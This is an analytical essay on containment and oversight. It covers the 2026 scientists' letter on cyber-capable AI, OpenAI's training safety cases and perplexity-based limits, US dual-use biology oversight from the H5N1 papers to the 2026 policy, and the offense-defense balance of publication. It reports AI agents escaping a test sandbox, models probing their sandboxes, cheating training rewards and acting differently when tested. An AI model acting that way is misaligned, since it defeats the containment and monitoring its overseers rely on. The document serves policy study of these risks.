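In October 2026, several hundred scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter about containment. Arab48 reported 406 signatures in *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), and Infocom counted 499 five days later, on 19 October. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI.

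The letter makes three main recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes. Organisations that build, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should immediately contain them securely and, at first, air-gap them by default (keep them off all outside networks). An international body should then standardise safer ways to give models wider access. Finally, organisations should have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a register and eventually make it public.

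Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, did not sign. Arab48, citing Reuters, reports that he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not in themselves evidence of a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree that engineering was at fault. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that basic measures such as isolating the test environment would have stopped some of them.

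LeCun's objection is a reason not to use these incidents to predict extinction, but it doesn't weaken the case for containment, because safety engineering is meant to deal with engineering failures. Aviation regulators don't have to decide whether aeroplanes threaten humanity before they investigate a crash caused by a loose bolt. Walsh also draws the comparison with air accidents, which investigators study so that the whole industry can learn from them. A register would be especially useful for AI because victims may not know what happened, as two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not.

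Developers build agents to book travel, search for information and repair software, and an air-gapped agent can do little of this because it has no network connection. The signatories acknowledge this trade-off, so they recommend the air gap only until better standards exist. Some developers may decide they cannot wait that long, and the letter is not legally binding.

European officials see less need for new institutions. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, said that the AI Act already provides enough protection, according to the Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*. Her answer is only partly convincing, because although the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks during development, it exempts much research and testing before a product reaches the market,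 and the July incident happened during a test.

Unlike Asilomar's organizers, the proposed body's founders would consult governments and security experts as well as AI scientists. The public would still have little influence over the standards, and would learn about failures only after the register was opened. Mowshowitz notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body by early 2027. The public would have even less influence over a body run by the companies.

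### Safety cases for training

A standard can specify the barrier, such as an air gap, or require the laboratory to show that its barriers are good enough for a particular experiment. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often show this with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers make such arguments before developing a system as well as before deploying it.

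OpenAI adopted part of this idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability and makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

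The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures:

- Developers check training tasks for loopholes, so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating.
- The programs that grade the model cannot see its written reasoning. Otherwise, training might teach it to produce innocent-looking reasoning.
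- Saved versions of the model attack the sandbox, so that staff can find and close gaps.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically if it detects dangerous behaviour.

To write such a document, OpenAI would have had to explain before the July test why its sandbox would hold and how quickly staff would notice if it did not. This might not have revealed the unknown software flaw, but it could have led the company to plan for one. OpenAI now assumes that such flaws may exist. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. The company's models must also pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

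These rules have two weaknesses. The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them and still have an accident when its staff used the finished model. The company also reviews the argument it writes. The NIH's local committees had a similar conflict of interest, but they applied containment levels that someone else had set. OpenAI has no such external scale for deciding how strong a barrier a given model needs.

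### Limits on how capable a model may become

At Asilomar, scientists decided against some experiments because no containment was adequate. Several 2026 proposals would create a similar category of AI work. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

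According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI also says developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. In such an experiment, AI systems would build better AI systems without people. The danger comes entirely from running the experiment, since the process might go faster than people could follow.

An option to slow down is of little use unless developers agree when to exercise it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to decide. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,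 then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A lower score means better predictions, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on a geometric average, and a score of 0.70 would mean about 50%. OpenAI reports that striking abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

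He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed each one until they can understand and monitor models well enough to continue. That milestone might be a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a current practice he expects to become less reliable. Outsiders would also look for flaws in a model's safety case before anyone first used the model. He does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out.

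Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because it measures the model rather than the computing used to train it. The university team's method would let a laboratory train a powerful model with a tenth of the computing, which might keep the model below a computing limit. But the method could improve the model's perplexity score only by making the model better at prediction.

However, the measure misses much of what makes models capable. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. According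 to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that the measure has this gap and that companies test on different texts.

Comparing companies' models is a smaller problem. David Manheim, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which gives them lower scores per token without better predictions. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the score per byte. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test set and method of dividing text. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the harder objection that a company could deliberately worsen a model's score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. He would prefer limits on computing power, and adds that a cap on models would not stop a company from accumulating better methods,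 which it could use as soon as the cap was lifted.

### A microbe's hazard and a model's hazard

Biosafety levels work because researchers usually know what organism they are handling. A laboratory that orders a known virus can look up how it spreads and prepare the right room before it arrives. But AI developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Even with OpenAI's scores available, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

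Recombinant DNA research is a closer parallel to AI experiments than work with a known virus, because nobody knew what the new organisms would do. Biologists based their estimates of the hazard on the organisms that supplied the DNA and the bacteria that received it. AI developers can make a similar estimate based on the previous model. They can also test saved versions during training, which is one reason to require documentation before a run continues as well as before it starts.

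But somebody has to do the testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of the ability that made them dangerous. A laboratory has to decide how strong the sandbox should be before it knows the result. The prudent rule would be to assume that every new frontier model is more capable than the last, and to start with the strongest containment available. This is expensive, but only a few companies train such models. The rule would be harder to justify for thousands of small university projects, so regulators would need a threshold. Any threshold based on computing power would keep going out of date as training got cheaper.

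Biological containment also has no good equivalent in a hacking test. Berg's generation could weaken the bacteria and still learn what they wanted to know about the DNA. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse harmful actions, but testers have to reduce those safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the safeguards are weakest when the test environment has the most to contain.

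The outer barrier is also less dependable than a sealed room, because a model trained to find software flaws can look for them in its own sandbox, whereas a microbe does not search for cracks. A more capable model will find more flaws. OpenAI sensibly has its strongest models attack the sandbox, but a successful defence against today's models is only weak evidence that the sandbox will hold against the next one. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. Regulators could not relax the rules as the NIH did, because each new model would require fresh evidence, while the bacteria in the NIH's experiments stayed much the same from year to year.

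These differences weaken the case for copying biosafety levels directly, but they strengthen the case for some kind of containment, because a hazard that is hard to predict and actively probes its barriers needs more caution than a predictable, passive one.

Containment ends when a model leaves the laboratory. Biologists now face this problem with organisms they release on purpose, such as the nitrogen-fixing bacteria that farmers use on millions of acres in the United States. Rice University reports that participants at the 2025 anniversary meeting discussed a separate set of safety levels for such releases. AI companies release agents on a much larger scale, but they can still monitor and withdraw agents whose models run on the companies' own machines.

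Anyone can repeat the experiment outside the laboratory if the model is open-weight. Within a month of the publication of the genome model Evo 2, an outside user had put back the virus data its developers left out and posted the altered model online. People who download a model capable of hacking could likewise run it without a sandbox. The university team's paper would make this possible in more places, because cheaper training would bring such models within reach of groups that have never had a safety officer.

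## How well oversight of dual-use biology has worked

The argument for copying biology's rules on misuse assumes that those rules worked. Supporters can point out that biologists have worked under review for two decades and that no publicly known attack in that time relied on a published experiment, but critics can cite long delays and alarming papers that journals published anyway. The United States has the longest record of such oversight, and much of it concerns a few experiments on influenza.

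### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile added a single gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but its relative smallpox does, and the researchers had published their method. Later that year, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died.

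A National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, considered what biologists should do about such risks. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of experiment that someone should review before the work begins. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
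- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- help a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee proposed that the local biosafety committees, which American institutions had set up after the Asilomar conference, review these experiments and refer the hard cases to a national body. It did not want a government censor and left decisions about publication to authors and journals.

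The report led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board can advise officials but cannot stop an experiment or a paper. In 2007 the board merged some of the seven categories and added two, producing the list that Grinbaum and Adomaitis later adapted to language models. Policies changed repeatedly over the next two decades, but the July 2026 policy still uses almost the same seven outcomes.

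### The 1918 influenza virus

NSABB faced its first hard case soon after it started work. In October 2005, *Science* was about to publish work in which a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had rebuilt the live virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, and the virus then disappeared. The team rebuilt it using genes that scientists had recovered from preserved tissue and from a body buried in Alaskan permafrost.

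Shortly before publication, federal health officials asked the board for its opinion. It unanimously supported publication, with added text on safety precautions and public health benefits. The full genetic sequence also became public. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published the paper even against the board's advice, unless the government had classified it.

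The board therefore had very little influence over the result. The virus already existed, the journal had accepted the paper, and the editor did not think he needed permission. A recommendation against publication would have tested the system properly, and the board made one six years later.

### The H5N1 papers

Two teams with NIH funding tried to find out which mutations would let H5N1, a bird flu virus, spread through the air between mammals. The virus had rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and some virologists doubted that it ever could. The teams worked with ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

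Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam put three mutations into an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times so that it could adapt. The final virus spread through the air to healthy ferrets in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a hybrid virus with a surface protein from H5N1 and the other genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. With four mutations in the H5N1 protein, the hybrid also spread through the air.

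Officials asked NSABB to assess the papers only after the teams had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. In December the board recommended that the journals print the general findings but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work, advice it had never given before. The government agreed and planned to share the full papers privately with researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, a group of 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted about a year.

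The plan for private sharing soon met two problems. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied virus samples and wanted the results, and nobody had a system for deciding which laboratories could see the missing details. In February the World Health Organization convened a group made up mostly of influenza and public health specialists. The group concluded that partial publication was impractical and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

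NSABB examined revised manuscripts at the end of March and reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board said the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable harmful misuse. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. It added that international cooperation on influenza depended on sharing information freely. Fouchier's revised paper also eased some fears by making clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

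*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because it considered his methods controlled technology under EU rules. Fouchier objected that his work was basic research, which the rules exempt, but applied under protest. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

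The case is often cited as proof that publication review fails, and it does show that review at that stage comes too late. By then the experiments were finished, many people already knew the results, and Fouchier had described his at a conference. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide. An American advisory board, two journals, a UN agency and the Dutch government all took part in the decision, and none of them could have made it alone. The review did lead to a more careful explanation of the findings, but it delayed publication by several months.

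### How a review works

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) the day before NSABB's March 2012 meeting ended. The policy moved review much closer to the start of a project. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins for the seven kinds of outcome. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees.

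The 2024 policy from the U.S. Government contains the most detailed version of the procedure. A team that wanted to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals would have gone through it as follows:

1. The lead researcher checks whether the project uses a listed agent and could reasonably be expected to produce a listed outcome.
2. If so, the researcher tells the funding agency in the grant proposal.
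3. The agency assesses the proposal's scientific merit. If it is considering funding the work, it notifies the institution.
4. A review committee at the institution confirms or corrects the researcher's classification, and the agency checks the committee's answer.
5. The committee and the researcher weigh risks against benefits and write a risk mitigation plan. The plan covers how the team will do the experiments and how it will communicate the results.
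6. The agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks and whether the plan is good enough. If the work could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, a panel from several disciplines at the agency's parent department advises it first.
7. If a worrying result appears unexpectedly during the research, the team stops and goes back to the committee.

Only the experiments under review have to wait for approval, so the rest of a project can go ahead. A plan might require a weakened strain, better locks or a different way to answer the same question. The procedure settles most questions about publication before there are results to publish. Nobody had done this for the H5N1 papers.

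Oversight also relies heavily on the lead researcher. A committee normally looks at a project because the researcher has reported it, and reporting brings extra work and a possible refusal. The agency can ask about projects on its own initiative, but it has to notice them first.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

American policy has changed direction several times since H5N1, often after an accident or a change of government.

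| Date | Action | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First DURC policy | Agencies check funded work on 15 agents |
| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Institutions set up review committees |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stops work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | A department-level panel reviews the riskiest proposals; the pause ends |
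| May 2024 | Combined policy | Replaces the three policies above with one, with more agents and nine outcomes |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspends federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and orders a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy now in force | Drops the agent list and bans federal funding for the most dangerous work |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. It initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. NSABB and a team of consultants spent much of the next three years working out how to judge such research. The resulting 2017 framework required a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services to review proposals likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

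A new review of the rules began in 2022. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, an article written during that review, found "substantial gaps" in American oversight. The review led to a 2024 policy that gave institutions a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed the order that led to its replacement. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners assessed the policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. Institutions that had written procedures and trained staff for it had to start again.

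The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months. The new policy, approved on 20 July 2026, judges research by its possible consequences. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens. Work with any microbe or toxin is now covered if it could produce one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society.

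Under the 2024 policy, an agency could fund dangerous work if it found that the benefits justified the risks. The U.S. government's 2026 policy bans funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome with serious consequences. If the outcome is merely possible, a single national review body has to confirm that the project stays out of the banned category. Mitigation plans now have to ensure that the dangerous experiment does not happen, whereas the old plans could set conditions for doing it safely.

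Whether work is banned or subject to review therefore depends on whether its risk is "substantial", a word the policy does not define. The U.S. Government says the new policy replaces several "complex and subjective" policies with one clear standard, but some scientists disagree. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

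The new system was still not fully working in late 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the national review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, showed no NIH guidance and described the flagged work as still paused. By then, some of these projects had been waiting well over a year to learn whether they were allowed.

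### How much research the rules reached

The government has published very little about how many projects reviewers changed or refused. The 2017 panel appears to have examined only three or four proposals in its first five years. They included influenza work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the panel approved. The department did not name the panel's members or publish their reasoning, so outsiders could not judge whether the review had improved the experiments.

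The panel's small number of cases could mean that very little research is dangerous, or that dangerous research never reached it. The panel saw only what funding agencies referred to it. For example, NIH staff decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research, partly done in Wuhan, fell outside the framework. That decision became a major political controversy after 2020, although nobody has shown that the funded experiments caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Whether or not the decision was right, the staff who made it worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research.

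The original list of 15 agents also left out coronaviruses, even though SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus and tested the result in mice. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work. The NIH then asked why nobody had consulted it, and the university replied that the experiments had not used NIH money in a way that required consultation.

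Rules attached to grants constrain private research even less. Canadian scientists funded by an American drug company rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA fragments and published the method in 2018. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but someone could use much the same technique to recreate smallpox. The project fell outside American DURC rules because it was privately funded, took place in Canada, and used a virus the rules did not cover.

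American institutions that take federal money must screen all their life sciences research for dangerous work, including privately funded projects. Under the 2026 policy, they also report such projects to their main federal funder every year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to PolicyRisk, the 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days for research without federal funding. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group.

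Some laws do bind everyone, such as the one that makes it a crime to develop or stockpile biological agents as weapons (notice of the 2014 policy, Federal Register, 2014). That law depends on what the agents are for, so it does not apply to a scientist who makes a dangerous virus for peaceful reasons and publishes the method. The gap is larger abroad, since fewer than 25 countries have a formal framework for overseeing DURC.

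### What review has cost

The delays are easier to document than the benefits. The influenza researchers' voluntary pause lasted about a year, the 2014 funding pause lasted more than three years, and the suspension that began in May 2025 had not ended 18 months later. A project can lose its staff and samples in that time, even if reviewers decide it was harmless.

H5N1 was already spreading among American dairy cows by the time of the National Academies workshop in 2025. According to the National Academies, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued there that scientists knew too little about the threat because such obstacles had made research on it so difficult. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar warnings about the new policy from infectious disease specialists.

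These are expert opinions, and nobody has measured how much sooner an unrestricted field would have understood the virus. Critics of the ferret experiments have long argued that safer methods, such as work with isolated viral proteins, could answer many of the same questions. But a pause sets back everyone whose work might qualify, including people who would have passed the review. A vague rule affects even more research, because careful researchers will avoid topics close to those it restricts.

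The penalties in the 2026 policy could strengthen that effect. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A team that realises its work may fall into the banned category must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Prompt reporting is sensible, but a scientist who fears punishment for an honest misjudgement has a reason to choose a different virus or to avoid examining an odd result closely.

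### The screening of bioRxiv

Journals can catch some papers that earlier reviews missed. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the same workshop that editors handle these cases one at a time, usually by consulting several experts, and have no good general solution. Authors can post a manuscript on a preprint server, which checks it much more quickly than a journal does.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially dangerous information appears on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of listed agents, certain laboratory techniques and policy terms. The search matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, such as whether the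 work altered which species a virus could infect.

The model scored every paper three times. Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 of 1,000 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. They conclude that openly available abstracts routinely contain information close to what DURC rules cover and want preprint servers to monitor for it. One flagged paper studied how bat coronaviruses jump to other species, which is useful to know before an outbreak.

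The language model read only 1,000 of the 2,361 papers that a keyword search had picked out from a collection of more than 50,000, though the study will probably often be quoted as a screening of the whole collection. If the same proportion held for all 2,361, the flagged papers would make up about 1% of the original collection. That figure would describe the papers' topics rather than the danger they pose. The researchers did not read methods sections, where a practical recipe would be, and had no large-scale check by human experts.

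The scores also depend heavily on which model assigns them. On the keyword-selected papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while an open-weight OpenAI model gave 0.19. The consistency of GPT-4.1's repeated scores fell short of the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria, and of the looser standard for exploratory work on nine. The paper also uses different names for some criteria in different places. The fourth, for example, is altered host range in one chart and increased transmissibility in a table.

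Random bioRxiv papers that matched no keyword scored almost zero, as did papers from arXiv, the server that AI researchers use. The method can therefore distinguish pathogen research from other subjects. Sharma and colleagues did not establish which of the 232 projects a committee had already reviewed and approved, so their results do not show whether oversight failed. Automatic screening might still help editors choose which abstracts to send to an expert.

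### Why prevented misuse is hard to count

A successful review produces an attack that does not happen, and nobody can observe that. Biological attacks are also so rare that a long quiet period proves little. Suppose that the chance of a serious attack in any year is 2% without review and 1% with it. The chance of seeing no attack in 20 years would then be about 67% without review and 82% with it. Review would have halved the risk, yet two quiet decades would be the likeliest outcome either way. (The percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

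The 1918 flu virus's sequence has been public since 2005 and the methods of the H5N1 experiments since 2012, and no attack is known to have used either. This is weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated. Attackers may have lacked the skill, chosen easier weapons or never wanted to start a pandemic that would also kill their own side, and any of these could change. The 2001 anthrax attack is no better guide to the risks of publication, because the FBI blamed a scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately at an Army laboratory, and reviewing papers would not have stopped him.

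Regulators could measure the process instead. They could give the same proposal to several committees and see whether they reach the same decision, or count how often reviewers replace an experiment with a safer one. The national body has the power to audit researchers' negative declarations. If it audited a random sample and published the result, that could provide an estimate of how many dangerous projects go unreported. The 2026 policy requires an annual public report on the body's recommendations, which is more than the 2017 panel provided.

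### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson for AI is to review hazardous work early. By the time anyone assessed the H5N1 papers, the viruses existed and secrecy had become impractical. An AI laboratory is in a similar position once it has trained a model and announced a release date. But biologists can often tell from a proposal what an experiment might produce, while a model's abilities may emerge only during training. The duty to stop and report an unexpected result may therefore be more useful for AI than the form a researcher fills in at the start. This duty works only if the laboratory notices the result, and OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents had escaped in July 2026.

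AI review would also need somebody with clear authority to decide. The H5N1 papers passed between advisers, editors and governments, and the 2017 panel had authority but worked anonymously. The new national body for biology must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It aims to decide ordinary cases within 90 days and urgent ones within 30. Our university team could plan around those targets, even if it disliked the decision.

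Lists of dangerous agents transfer badly from biology to AI research. A list of viruses lets a committee quickly decide that most projects need no further review, but AI research has no comparable set of named hazards, apart from special cases such as pathogen data. Biology's list also left out coronaviruses, and the government has since abandoned it. Oversight now relies on a list of outcomes, which works tolerably in biology because a laboratory can test whether a virus spreads more easily between mammals. In AI research, an outcome such as "makes models more capable" would cover most of the field.

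The 2026 policy does little to fill this gap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that for AI, the policy calls only for monitoring by a federal group. The policy's rules do apply, however, once a team proposes to make a dangerous virus that a computer has designed.

Of the controls used in biology, control through grants transfers least well to AI. Five years without federal funding could end a university biologist's career, but private companies pay for most work on language models, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis pointed out. The university team might have to submit its cheaper training method for review because it had a government grant, while a company that discovered the same method would not. Biology has a similar gap, since stopping dangerous research at every American organisation would take further legislation, according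 to the first footnote of the 2026 policy.

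## Whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders

A paper on a new kind of attack can show criminals how to carry it out and their targets how to stop it. Serious attacks are too rare for researchers to learn which effect is larger by counting them, so they study the steps between a publication and its use. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether publishing a result increases or reduces its misuse. It leaves aside the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and economic growth, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

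### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication helps attackers only if they would not have gained the knowledge anyway, and some would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other criminals. Researchers often add that a paper does little harm because another team will soon publish the same thing, or because most of it is already in the literature. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both arguments. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because if everyone justifies publishing by pointing to what others publish, the field will never withhold anything.

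Their rule conflicts with the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues, which takes whatever is already available as the baseline. Their rule makes sense for a field that can coordinate. But a team that keeps quiet while its competitors publish gives up its paper and prevents very little, as Szilard learned when Joliot's group refused to join his 1939 pact to withhold results.

To use a published result, attackers must find the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires, which can range from a laptop to years of work and costly equipment. Research meant for defence can also help attackers, because a description of a detector shows them what to avoid.

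The people who gain most from publication are those who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency might work out the university team's cheaper training method unaided, and a lone fraudster could do nothing with it, but a criminal group with a few engineers and some rented chips would gain a lot. Published code is most useful to less skilled groups, and published model weights are most useful to those who cannot afford to train a model.

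Defenders gain under the same two conditions, and a warning helps them little if the danger was already obvious. Their gain also depends on how many more people start working on a solution after reading the paper, and on whether a solution exists. A superficial weakness is easier to remove than one that is basic to how a system works. Some attacks are hard to detect, and others overwhelm any defence.

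Finally, the solution has to spread. The owner of a website can protect every user by changing the site's code. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so each building's owner would have had to replace the locks. The case for publication is even weaker in nuclear engineering. In the 1960s, a centrifuge design would have brought India or Pakistan closer to a bomb without helping either country build better bunkers.

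### An example with invented numbers

Suppose *N* criminal groups would like to use a new method of imitating voices on the telephone, and *K* of them would get it even if nobody published it. Publication gives it to a share *u* of the others. Each group with the method does harm *h* a year. Publication also allows defenders to build a countermeasure, which stops a share *e* of the harm to those who adopt it, and a share *a* of potential victims do. The yearly harm is then

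- if the method stays secret: *K* × *h*
- if someone publishes it: [*K* + *u* × (*N* − *K*)] × *h* × (1 − *e* × *a*).

The table assumes 100 interested groups (half of which could use a published method), $1 million of harm per group, and a countermeasure that stops 80% of the harm. All these figures are invented.

| Groups with the method anyway | Groups with it after publication | Victims who adopt the defence | Harm if secret | Harm if published |
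|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 50% | $40 million | $42 million |
| 40 | 70 | 60% | $40 million | $36.4 million |
| 20 | 60 | 60% | $20 million | $31.2 million |

Publication does slightly more harm than secrecy if half of the potential victims adopt the defence, and less if 60% do. The break-even point is about 54%. But if only 20 groups would have had the method anyway, publication is clearly worse even at 60% adoption. Nobody could estimate these quantities closely enough before publication to be sure of the answer, so two careful people could easily disagree about the same paper. The calculation also assumes that defenders learn nothing without publication. If the telephone companies would have built the countermeasure anyway, publication would only add attackers.

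### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

The case for publication is strongest in computer security, and AI researchers have taken many of their arguments from that field. Under coordinated disclosure, which Microsoft's team borrowed for its protein paper, the finder of a flaw tells the program's maker privately and publishes the details once the maker releases a fix (a patch) or an agreed period has passed. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever and would have less reason to repair it.

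Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws usually favours defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so keeping it secret protects less. In the example's terms, *K*, *e* and *a* are all high.

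The web browser Firefox shows how well the practice can work. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's models found 22 flaws in it, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a single release. Mozilla later got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

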